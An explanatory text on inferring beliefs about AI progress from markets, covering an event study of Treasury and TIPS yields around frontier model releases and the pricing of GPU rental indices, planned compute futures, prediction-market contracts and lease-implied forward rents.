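An analyst who picks memorable AI news will tend to pick the news after which markets moved, so the events should be chosen by a rule. Andrews and Farboodi use releases of new models, which reveal less about company finances than earnings reports do. They chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the labs most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The sample is every major update to those labs' flagship models from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. That gives 31 models on 30 dates, since GPT-4 and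 the first Claude came out on the same day.

Even a clear rule for dating model releases leaves some choices open. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, while the current version dates it to 15 May. The current version also moves Google's Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 back to September, when the company released a preview. Investors could have learned something on any of these dates.

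Some dates also coincide with bigger news. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. An event study needs enough dates for such coincidences to average out, and it assumes that labs don't time their releases to suit the bond market.

### Windows and leaks

The window is the period around each date over which the analyst measures the price change. News about a model can reach investors before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before it was released. News can also take time to affect prices. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the large fall in Nvidia's shares that people attributed to it came on 27 January.

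A longer window catches more of this, but also more unrelated news. Suppose the 10-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points) a day. Over the 31 trading days from 15 before a release to 15 after, unrelated news would typically move it by 6 × √31, or about 33 basis points. Averaging over 30 separate events reduces this noise to 33/√30, or about 6 basis points. With 30 days on each side, the averaged noise is nearly 9 basis points. An average response of 10 basis points would be large for a product launch, yet it would be only 1.6 times the noise in the shorter window and 1.2 times in the longer one.

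Andrews and Farboodi report both windows, ±15 and ±30 trading days, and call the longer one their baseline.

### Overlapping releases

The windows overlap, so a simple average would count the same movement in yields several times. Thirty windows of 61 days contain 1,830 days, but the sample has only about 800 trading days. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, when an average trading day fell into about four windows.

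Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by running a regression on daily yield changes:

yield change on day t = sum of α_j over all releases for which t is day j + error.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The yield change on 7 August is therefore α₂ (the usual effect two days after a release) plus α₀ (the usual effect on release day), plus noise and the effects of any other nearby releases. Adding up the estimated α's over the window gives the total effect of a typical release.

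The regression is strictly valid only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. GPT-5 and Grok 1.5 presumably had different effects. The regression also can't make up for a shortage of ordinary days to compare with, and by 2025 there were hardly any left.

### How often chance would do the same

With so few events, the usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable. Andrews and Farboodi instead run the same regression on 5,000 sets of random placebo dates. If 100 of those sets produce a fall at least as large as the real one, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. Each set has as many dates in each calendar year as the real list. Otherwise, a general fall in yields during 2025, the year with the most releases, could look like an effect of AI.

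A lab may rush out a model because a rival just released one, which would make real releases cluster in a way that random dates don't. The second test therefore keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If the true alignment gives a larger fall than nearly all the false ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

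Andrews and Farboodi also look at twelve bond series, covering seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS. If the series were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Yields of different maturities move together, so the true chance is lower, but it is still too high to ignore. To correct for this, they compare the most extreme change among the twelve series with the most extreme change among the twelve for each set of placebo dates, which gives one p-value for the whole group.

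### What happened to yields

Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Both TIPS and ordinary Treasury yields fell. The table gives the corrected p-values, including those for releases split by whether forecasters treated them as good or bad news about the speed of AI progress.

| Releases and test | ±15 trading days | ±30 trading days |
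|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster", random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| "Faster", shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower", random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| "Slower", shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence from all releases together is suggestive. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two windows gives 0.078 for the test with random dates. None of these corrections accounts for an analyst's other choices, such as which labs to include.

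Yields followed their placebo average until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then dropped, so much of the fall came before the public saw the model. Leaks could explain this, but two or three weeks is longer than METR had early access to GPT-4.5. The link between releases and yields would be more convincing if the largest move came on release day.

PIMCO's own calculation covers 43 release days since January 2023. On those days, the real interest rate that investors could lock in for the five years starting five years ahead fell by about 100 basis points in total, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period. If this rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, the total over 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 39, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. This supports the idea that the rate behaves differently on release days, but PIMCO's list overlaps with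 the one Andrews and Farboodi use, so it is not an independent test.

The result for "faster" releases held up in most checks. Dropping any single date, including the one after the Silicon Valley Bank collapse, made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant. The fall in longer-maturity yields remained after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. It was also unusual compared with yield moves around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. Adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek left the direction unchanged but weakened the evidence.

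### Faster and slower progress

To tell whether a release impressed or disappointed people, Andrews and Farboodi use a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test with adversarial judges and tasks in robotics. They call a release "faster" if the median forecast moved to an earlier date over the 15 trading days on either side of it, and "slower" if the forecast moved to a later date.

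Yields fell clearly around the 17 faster releases and did not change significantly around the 13 slower ones. This alone does not establish that the two groups differ, because 13 events may be too few to detect a similar fall. A rank correlation tests the difference more directly. It ranks the releases by how far the forecast date moved and again by how far the yield moved, then measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

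In the ±15-day window, the correlation was 0.50 for the 10-year Treasury yield and 0.61 for the 10-year TIPS yield, with a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all maturities. Yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward more. In the ±30-day window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22 and the p-value rose to 0.441.

The 0.003 is probably too low. The test treats the releases as independent, but OpenAI, xAI and Google released models on 12, 17 and 18 November 2025. The windows around those dates are almost the same, so nearly the same pair of numbers is counted three times. There are therefore fewer than 30 independent observations, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

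Share prices showed no comparable pattern. Nvidia and the S&P 500 mostly followed their placebo averages around both faster and slower releases. This is limited evidence against a response, because a 5% move in Nvidia's shares could easily go unnoticed. If the shares typically move by 3% a day, the average over thirty separate 61-day windows has a standard error of about 4%.

### How the first version differed

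The July 2025 paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, by the same four labs and DeepSeek. It took simple averages over 15 events, using windows of ±5 and ±15 days, and did not run a regression to account for overlapping windows. It also did not split the events by Metaculus forecasts. Long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points in the ±15-day window. For the 10-year Treasury, the p-value was 0.032 in the ±15-day window and 0.120 in the ±5-day window, uncorrected for multiple tests. When Andrews and Farboodi first changed the title, they kept the 2023–24 sample and found that both the mean and median responses were negative.

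If releases tell investors a lot about AI, yields should move more than usual around them, in one direction or the other. In the first version, Andrews and Farboodi checked the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, and found that yields moved about as much as on other dates. The moves were more consistently downwards, however. Andrews and Farboodi said this was the opposite of what they had expected.

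The newer version has twice as many dates and a better method. But it includes the old period, so it is only partly a new test of the original finding.

### The Treasury-to-TIPS price ratio

Yields might have fallen because investors came to think money was less likely to become useless, either because humanity went extinct or because AI made everything abundant. The discount factor is zero in both cases, so bond prices cannot distinguish between them. However, Andrews and Farboodi have a way to test whether such outcomes explain the whole response.

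Suppose an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS both pay off in twenty years, and z is the probability that money will have no use by then. The ordinary bond costs (1 − z) × A and the TIPS costs (1 − z) × B, where A and B are what the bonds would be worth if money were sure to keep its use. If A is $0.40, B is $0.60 and z is 10%, the prices are $0.36 and $0.54. If z falls to 5%, the prices rise to $0.38 and $0.57, and both yields fall by about 0.28 percentage points. The ratio of the prices stays at two-thirds because 1 − z cancels out, so any change in the ratio must come from something other than z.

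The ratio hardly moved at short maturities around the releases, but it rose at long ones. The rise became marginally significant at nine years and more significant at longer maturities. Ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

This rules out a change in z as the whole explanation, but z could still have played a large part. Suppose z fell and investors separately lowered their inflation forecasts. The TIPS price would rise entirely because of z, and the ratio would rise because of inflation. The fall in real yields, which matters more for AI timelines, could therefore still come entirely from a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

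### From basis points to beliefs

To measure how far beliefs moved, Andrews and Farboodi use a model much like the earlier yield formula, r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ². Here δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, which now includes abundance as well as extinction. They apply the model to real forward rates for periods starting ten years ahead, to give AI time to affect growth. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around a release than around an average date.

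If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, γ × (change in g) = −0.098, so with γ at 2, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.049 percentage points. If extreme outcomes explain it, each release lowered their annual probability by 0.098 percentage points. Any mixture of the two that adds up to the same total fits equally well. The combined effect was 0.132 percentage points in the first version of the paper, which used ordinary Treasuries and rates starting four years ahead.

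Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but it should lower distant forward rates more than near ones, because when investors are unsure about long-run growth, their uncertainty about consumption builds up each year. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern. Their result concerns uncertainty about the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about whether individual workers fear for their jobs.

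The numbers are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news raised it in the meantime, investors would have had to start with an annual chance of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over thirty years. That alone would have added nearly three points to a real yield that was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The fall in expected growth also depends on γ, and would be about 5.5 points with γ at 0.53, the average slope that Chow and colleagues found across countries.

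Andrews and Farboodi call some of the model's assumptions implausible and suggest looking for other explanations, which seems right. The translation is most useful as evidence that the simple model, in which one representative investor prices every asset, is incomplete.

### Why yields might fall on good news

Most of the alternatives accept that investors think AI will raise growth, and look for another reason to pay more for bonds.

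The gains from AI may go to shareholders while the people who price safe bonds lose out, as in Maresca's 2026 model. MIT Sloan quotes Farboodi making a related point about the 2025 results, that people expect AI to disrupt the labour market. If so, good AI news should raise the price of all safe assets, including high-quality corporate bonds, and investment-grade corporate yields did fall around faster releases. But the size of the falls is hard to explain this way. Yields fall only modestly in Maresca's model, whereas thirty falls of 10 basis points would total three percentage points.

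Wealthy people might also save more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models this channel, and in the long run the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is their wealth and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 0.5, the rate is 2.7%. If their wealth doubles, it falls to 2%.

The January version of Caballero's paper emphasises that rising wealth lowers the return investors require. In the July version, investment pushes the interest rate up during the boom, and the rate ends up lower only once enough AI capital is in place. If so, good AI news should raise short-term real yields and lower distant ones. Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell most at short maturities around faster releases, which fits the July version poorly. The model also has only one interest rate, tied to the return on capital, so it does not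 explain why safe bonds in particular would gain.

Treasuries might instead have become safer. In the essay *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig point out that when growth slows, US tax revenue falls a lot and government spending hardly changes. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth raises revenue far more than spending, so bondholders have less reason to fear that the government will inflate its debt away.

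They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and, if fully priced in, lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points (a note to the essay gives 101). In their own event study of 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9.0 over fifteen. Either drop would mean that a typical release raised expected growth by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The simple model requires a much less believable change in beliefs, in the opposite direction.

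If this explanation is right, expected inflation and the term premium should fall, and investors should pay slightly more for the safety and liquidity of Treasuries. PIMCO estimates that the term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long yields, although models of the premium can misclassify a change in expectations about AI as a change in the premium.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of safer debt in credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The price of insuring US government debt showed no clear pattern around releases. Lustig (2026) finds in *America's Risky Debt* that news of larger deficits raises Treasury yields through the term premium, expected inflation and the loss of the safety premium, but has no systematic effect on default swaps. If budget news doesn't move the swaps, AI news would not be expected to either, so the lack of a pattern around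 releases is weak evidence that the debt didn't become safer.

Corporate bonds are a better test. If only Treasuries had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around faster releases. Instead, it narrowed slightly, though not significantly, and it widened around slower releases. AI news may also have made companies safer, which would hide the effect. Comparing US yields with those on inflation-linked bonds from other rich countries would help, because a better US budget should affect those bonds much less.

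De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) point out in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that data-centre construction should push yields up. Horwich (2026) finds in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that weaker housing investment offsets this for now. The upward pressure may be real but too gradual to appear in yields around model releases.

### Why slower releases did not raise yields

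None of these explanations accounts for the asymmetry. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them. And if investors' forecasts are unbiased, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases, leaving an average yield change close to zero.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 faster releases, and it still rose by 0.5 points around the 13 slower ones. A release could therefore push back the expected date for one demanding set of tests while making people more confident about AI in general.

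This account is plausible but rests on very little data. The probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had almost no room to rise after that, so nearly all of the difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. The probability did not change at all around nine of the slower releases. The account also requires AI progress to have surprised investors in the same direction for three years. This may well have happened, but the average fall would then depend on a run of surprises that might not continue.

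Bonds tend to earn slightly more on days of scheduled economic news, as compensation for risk, but this premium is too small to matter here. Andrews and Farboodi cite an estimate of about 3 basis points of return per announcement day. A 10-basis-point fall in the yield of a 10-year zero-coupon bond gives a return of about 1%, more than thirty times as much.

### Open-weight models

The labs in the main sample keep the trained parameters of their flagship models secret. Other labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the first version of the study to 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The open models came mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

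The regression is like the one above, with a ±15-day window, separate effects for open and closed releases, and a constant to remove the general trend in yields. Fifteen days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than fifteen days before it. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. When both kinds of release were pooled, the effect was close to zero. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less, falling 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open ones.

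The difference between open and closed releases is better established than the rise in yields after open ones. For 30-year Treasuries, the difference had a p-value below 0.01, while the rise alone had one between 0.04 and 0.08 and was harder to distinguish from the trend in some checks. Björkegren also split the releases by performance, distance from the best available model and, for open models, whether the lab was Chinese. None of these mattered as much as openness, nor did the direction of the Metaculus forecast, the split Andrews and Farboodi rely on. The two findings can be reconciled if good news lowers yields only when the model is closed. Björkegren's estimates are in that direction but extremely imprecise.

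Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases, since Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around both. Beliefs about who will benefit explain this better. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies, as in Maresca's and Caballero's economic models, while an open one may lead many firms to borrow and invest in using it. The safer-debt explanation fits less well, because the US government can tax growth from either kind of model.

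The pattern could also be a coincidence. DeepSeek's R1 came out eight trading days before Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their event windows share many days, and the regression had to divide the yield changes on those days between an open release and a closed one. Both papers' samples end in 2025, so the many models released in 2026 offer a cleaner test if the analyst fixes the dates, the window and the split between open and closed before looking at the yields.

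## Reading compute rental prices and forward curves

AI chip rents are much more closely tied to AI than bond yields are. Companies that train or run AI models rent chips by the hour, and the rent rises when the work becomes more valuable or chips become scarcer. A market price for renting a chip in 2029 would reflect how much traders expect AI to be worth that year and how many chips they expect to be available. Exchanges began announcing such markets in 2026, but most have not opened, so for now analysts have to work out forward prices from leases and bets.

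### The hour and the chip

Compute rental is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (the kind of chip that does most AI work) of a stated model. The two models that matter most here are Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. Nobody can store an hour of chip time today and sell it in 2029, so cash-and-carry trades can't tie the 2029 price to today's price, just as they can't for electricity.

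Some customers can still choose when to use compute, though a company whose users want immediate answers can't. A lab that expects rents to fall can postpone a training run, and one that expects them to rise can train early and keep the finished model. This pulls the prices of neighbouring months together, though much less tightly than storage would.

A chip lasts for years, and it is worth the present value of what it will earn in rent, after running costs, over its remaining life. Suppose a chip earns $12,000 after running costs in its first year, its earnings then fall by 30% a year, and buyers discount at 10%. By the formula for land, with growth of −30%, the chip is worth 12,000/(0.10 + 0.30) = $30,000. If buyers expected earnings to fall by only 20% a year, it would be worth $40,000. The chip's price therefore reflects a forecast of rents, but, like the price of land, it combines many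 years into a single number.

The chip's price also depends heavily on one seller. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts Nvidia's market share above 80% and argues that Nvidia's decisions largely determine chip prices. During the 2023 shortage, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000, and some buyers hoarded them. If Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, good news about AI lengthens the waiting list without raising the price. By contrast, many competing suppliers set rental prices, which can change daily.

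### How the indices are built

Private companies estimate the rental price of an H100 using different methods. No exchange publishes it the way the London Metal Exchange publishes the price of copper.

The start-up Silicon Data calculates the indices that the exchange operator CME Group wants to use for futures. CME Group's *Compute Futures* page describes them as measures of hourly on-demand rents (rents without any commitment) at neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The indices leave out hyperscalers, the giant cloud businesses of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data, told a government advisory committee that the data come from numerous neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a marketplace he co-founded (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*).

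Ornn, another start-up, also runs a marketplace and publishes an index of current rental prices. According to Semafor, both companies rely on spot prices from smaller neoclouds such as Crusoe and Nscale, and these prices tend to be more volatile than those large customers pay.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, publishes two measures of GPU rental prices. The first, described in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), is a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and SemiAnalysis checks the answers against actual transactions, including a few it arranged itself. The second, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly composite that averages prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with more weight on hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis rejects implausible jumps, reuses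 a provider's last price for a while if a new one is missing, and blends in survey data for the H100.

The table compares these measures for the same chip. The Silicon Data figures are medians for the second half of each year, as given in *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a paper on pricing compute contracts. The SemiAnalysis figures are for the last quarter of 2024, December 2025 and March 2026.

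| H100 rent per hour | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, marketplaces | $2.58 | $1.95 | not given |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | $3.91 | $2.81 | $2.80 |
| SemiAnalysis, on-demand | $2.85–3.15 | $2.20–3.00 | sold out |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | $1.90–2.10 | $1.45–2.00 | $2.00–2.70 |

In late 2024 an H100 rented for about $2 to almost $4 an hour, depending on the measure. Much of the gap comes from which providers each measure covers. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper about running AI models for scientific research, collected list prices in September 2026 and found $2 to $3.50 at specialist providers but $7 to $11 at Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. An index that gives more weight to large clouds like these will be higher. Customers who commit for a year also usually get a discount.

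The indices also disagreed about the direction of prices, which harms a forecast more than a constant gap between them would. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the one-year range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, or 38%, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. This may be because, according to SemiAnalysis, on-demand providers set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price moves. On-demand H100s sold out in February. An analyst who watched only the composite would have missed a large rise in demand for computing power. Posted prices can then catch up suddenly, and Semafor later cited Ornn data in which the H100's rent had risen 63% in a month.

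### The contracts the indices miss

SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals run for at least six months, at privately negotiated prices. The largest deals, mostly with AI labs, last four or five years and cover 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. These contracts would be the most useful for timelines, since they show what the people closest to AI research will pay for computing power in 2030 or 2031. But neither Silicon Data nor Ornn has access to the biggest companies' contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys terms of up to five years, but it publishes only the one-year prices and sells the rest to subscribers.

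Smalera (2026), in *The Compute Curve Prices the Wrong Companies*, adds that the best-known private AI companies signed long contracts years ago, so they no longer pay the rents in the public indices. A jump in the H100 index may reflect a few start-ups competing for leftover capacity. SemiAnalysis says short-term rentals are often residual capacity, and regards one-year contracts as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market because they take the overflow from large buyers.

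### The planned CME futures

CME Group plans one futures contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and another on its B200 index. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month. CME would list a contract for every month up to 36 months ahead and settle it in cash rather than computing time. A buyer who agreed to $2.50 an hour would gain 730 × $0.50 = $365 if the index settled at $3.00, and lose the same amount if it settled at $2.00.

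These contracts do not trade yet. In August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch them on 5 October, subject to approval by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The same month, the CFTC asked the public, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), whether such contracts could work when companies negotiate most rental prices privately. On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review to 9 November, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, counted more than 100 responses by late October.

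On 4 November CME agreed to a second delay, giving the regulator another 60 days on condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. That puts the earliest possible launch in early 2027, as reported in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), which relays articles in the Financial Times and The Information.

The CFTC's main worry is manipulation. Its request for comment describes how a provider might change a posted rent used in the index, or move chips away from a marketplace whose prices the index uses. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the index company Compute Desk, told the CFTC that people will probably manipulate indices of on-demand and short-term rents, because those markets are small and cheap to influence. Bahou sells a competing index, but Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, raises a similar concern, that related companies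 could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Manipulation would also make the forward curve a poor forecast, since traders would be predicting the distorted index rather than the rent that ordinary customers pay.

Some research papers describe planned compute futures as if they had already launched. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* states that CME, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and Architect Financial Technologies "have launched" cleared GPU-rental derivatives, but CME and ICE had only announced plans. Semafor describes Architect as already running a digital-asset exchange that includes GPU contracts, but Architect's regulated American exchange for compute futures was still a plan in August. A three-year "futures price" for an H100 in a 2026 paper may therefore come from a model rather than a trade.

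### What trades now

ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on Ornn's index and on another from the compute exchange NATIVX. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Nodal Exchange announced a rival contract on 3 September, based on Compute Desk's index and covering both H100 and B200 chips. That contract would also settle in cash.

The prediction market Kalshi does have live trading. In July it introduced forward curves for the B200, the H200 (an updated H100) and the older A100, with weekly and monthly dates up to a year ahead. Nobody can trade the curves themselves, but Kalshi's users can trade the underlying contracts, which settle on Ornn's index. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, has asked why the CFTC needs such a long review when Kalshi already offers something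 similar.

A Kalshi compute contract is a bet that the hourly rent for a GPU will reach some threshold. Semafor gives an example in which traders saw a 40% chance that B200s would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday. Contracts at several thresholds together imply a forward price. Suppose contracts that pay $1 cost 95 cents for a threshold of $4, 75 cents for $5, 40 cents for $6, 15 cents for $7 and nothing for $8. The difference between two neighboring prices is the implied chance that the rent will fall between those thresholds. That gives 20% for $4 to $5, 35% for $5 to $6, 25% for $6 to $7 and 15% for $7 to $8, which leaves 5% for anything below $4. If we use the midpoint of each band, and $3.50 for the lowest, the weighted average is $5.75, which is the implied forward price.

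These percentages are risk-neutral probabilities, so they contain a risk premium. But they cover the whole range of outcomes, while a futures price gives only an average. A contract that paid out if B200s rented for more than $50 an hour in 2029 would be quite close to a bet on extremely valuable AI. Kalshi's contracts end after one year, which is too soon to tell us much about most AI timelines.

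### Forward rents from leases

Leases of different lengths also imply forward prices. Suppose a neocloud charges $2.40 an hour for a 12-month lease and $2.10 for a 24-month lease. (These numbers are invented because two-year prices are not public.) The first year alone would cost $2.40 an hour, so the longer lease implies a price of (2 × $2.10) − $2.40 = $1.80 an hour for the second year.

That calculation ignores interest. If d is the value today of a dollar paid a year later, L₁ is the one-year rent and L₂ the two-year rent, the two ways of paying for both years have equal value when

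L₂ × (1 + d) = L₁ + d × (second-year rent).

At an interest rate of 10%, d is 0.909 and the second-year rent comes to $1.77. SemiAnalysis' contract prices assume that the customer pays 25% at the start. If that means a quarter of the whole two-year bill, the longer lease costs more in present value, which raises the second-year rent to about $1.82. Together, the two corrections add only about two cents to the original $1.80.

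Errors in the lease prices are more serious because the calculation magnifies them. If the true two-year rent is $2.00 instead of $2.10, the second-year rent falls from $1.80 to $1.60. Ignoring interest, the third-year rent is 3 × L₃ − 2 × L₂, so a 10-cent error in the three-year rent changes the result by 30 cents. The middle half of one-year H100 prices in March 2026 spanned 70 cents. If longer leases vary as much, forward rents calculated from a handful of quotes could be off by a dollar.

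Short and long contracts also tend to have different customers. SemiAnalysis finds that smaller AI companies mostly sign contracts of one to three years, while large labs mostly sign for four or five. A lab that rents tens of thousands of chips may get a lower price because its order is large, and an analyst could mistake that discount for an expectation that rents will fall.

Since April 2026, Silicon Data has sold a forward curve that shows the cost of locking in a chip for a given term and the future on-demand rents that those costs imply. The implied rents only partly reflect the industry's collective expectation, although SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) describes them that way. The same article reports that long contracts can cost more than on-demand rental because some companies will pay extra to be sure of getting chips.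 If a 24-month lease cost $2.60 and a 12-month lease $2.40, the implied second-year rent would be $2.80, but part of that could be a payment for guaranteed access, a kind of risk premium. The curve is also the output of a model fitted to rental data.

### Removing obsolescence

Even if demand for AI never changed, the rent on an H100 would tend to fall through obsolescence, as newer chips do the same work more cheaply. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to data from the research group Epoch AI and finds that the price of data-centre chips per unit of computing falls by about 30% a year, or about 41% at the lower numerical precision that many AI models now use.

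If an H100 rents for $2.50 today and its rent falls by 30% a year, it will rent for 2.50 × 0.7³ = $0.86 in three years. Now suppose the forward price for that date is $1.50. The forward price is 1.75 times what obsolescence alone would give, and the cube root of 1.75 is about 1.20. Something else must therefore be adding about 20% a year. In general,

forward rent = rent now × (1 − obsolescence)^T × (1 + residual)^T,

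where T is the number of years. The residual combines growth in demand, the supply of chips and the risk premium. It also absorbs any mistake in the rate of obsolescence, as the table shows for the same two prices.

| Assumed obsolescence per year | Rent in three years from obsolescence alone | Residual per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.28 | 5% |
| 25% | $1.05 | 12% |
| 30% | $0.86 | 20% |
| 41% | $0.51 | 43% |

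A forward price of $1.50 could thus imply almost no growth in demand relative to supply, or a boom.

One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The middle of the range fell from $3.05 to $2.40 over about three years, whereas obsolescence of 30% a year would have lowered it to $1.05. The residual was therefore about 32% a year, in a period without transformative AI. A forward curve with a residual of 20% would imply a smaller effect than the one that had just occurred.

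Rents also probably follow the price of computing less closely than this method assumes. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at standard AI precision, and an H100 about 990 trillion. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite rents were $3.68 for the B200 and about $2.80 for the H100. If customers paid only for raw computing, the H100 would have rented for about $1.62 at the B200's rent per operation. They paid more because B200s were scarce, and because some work, including a good deal of training, still runs cost-effectively on H100s. SemiAnalysis adds that before late 2025 most people had expected H100 rents to fall considerably as the newer chips arrived. Obsolescence lowers an older chip's rent only when enough newer chips are available to take over its work.

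Comparing two chips is better than assuming a rate of obsolescence for one. If forward curves existed for both the H100 and the B200, rising demand for computing would raise both curves, while faster replacement by newer models would lower the H100's curve relative to the B200's. The ratio between the curves would show how quickly traders expected the H100 to lose value relative to the B200. An analyst would still need to estimate how quickly the B200 itself was becoming obsolete.

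### When the supplier might fail

A lease is worth less if the provider may go bankrupt before it ends. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) combines this risk with obsolescence and values a contract signed in late 2024 for an H100 hour in late 2026. The calculation starts from a rent of $2.58.

The paper divides a chip's life into stages. In the middle stage, after the chip's successor has come out, its rent falls 25% a year. In the next stage, its rent starts from a lower level and falls 20% a year. Nvidia's past release schedule suggests an 84% chance that the H100 is still in the middle stage after two years, with a rent of $1.57, and a 16% chance that it has reached the next stage, with a rent of $1.04. The probability-weighted average is about $1.49.

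Next comes the provider, in this case the neocloud CoreWeave. The yields on CoreWeave's bonds imply a default rate of about 7% a year, and so an 87% chance of surviving for two years. Customers would recover some of their money after a bankruptcy, and would lose a little to ordinary outages:

0.87 × $1.49 + $0.12 − $0.04 = $1.37 (after rounding).

Supplier risk lowers the forward price by about 8%, and the price varies only from $1.37 to $1.45 across the providers in the paper. Applied Digital has a higher default rate than CoreWeave but a slightly higher forward price, because its debt is secured by collateral and the paper assumes a better recovery. Default risk therefore affects the price less than the choice of obsolescence rate does, at least for healthy companies. It still distorts comparisons between leases of different lengths, because the provider has more time to fail during a longer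 lease. A futures contract avoids this distortion because a clearing house guarantees payment.

The $1.37 relies on an obsolescence rate taken from Nvidia's release schedule, so it is not a market forecast. The paper uses the schedule because spot and forward prices reveal only the combined effect of interest, convenience yield, trading costs and obsolescence. The same difficulty arose with copper. The paper also puts no risk premium on risks that traders cannot hedge.

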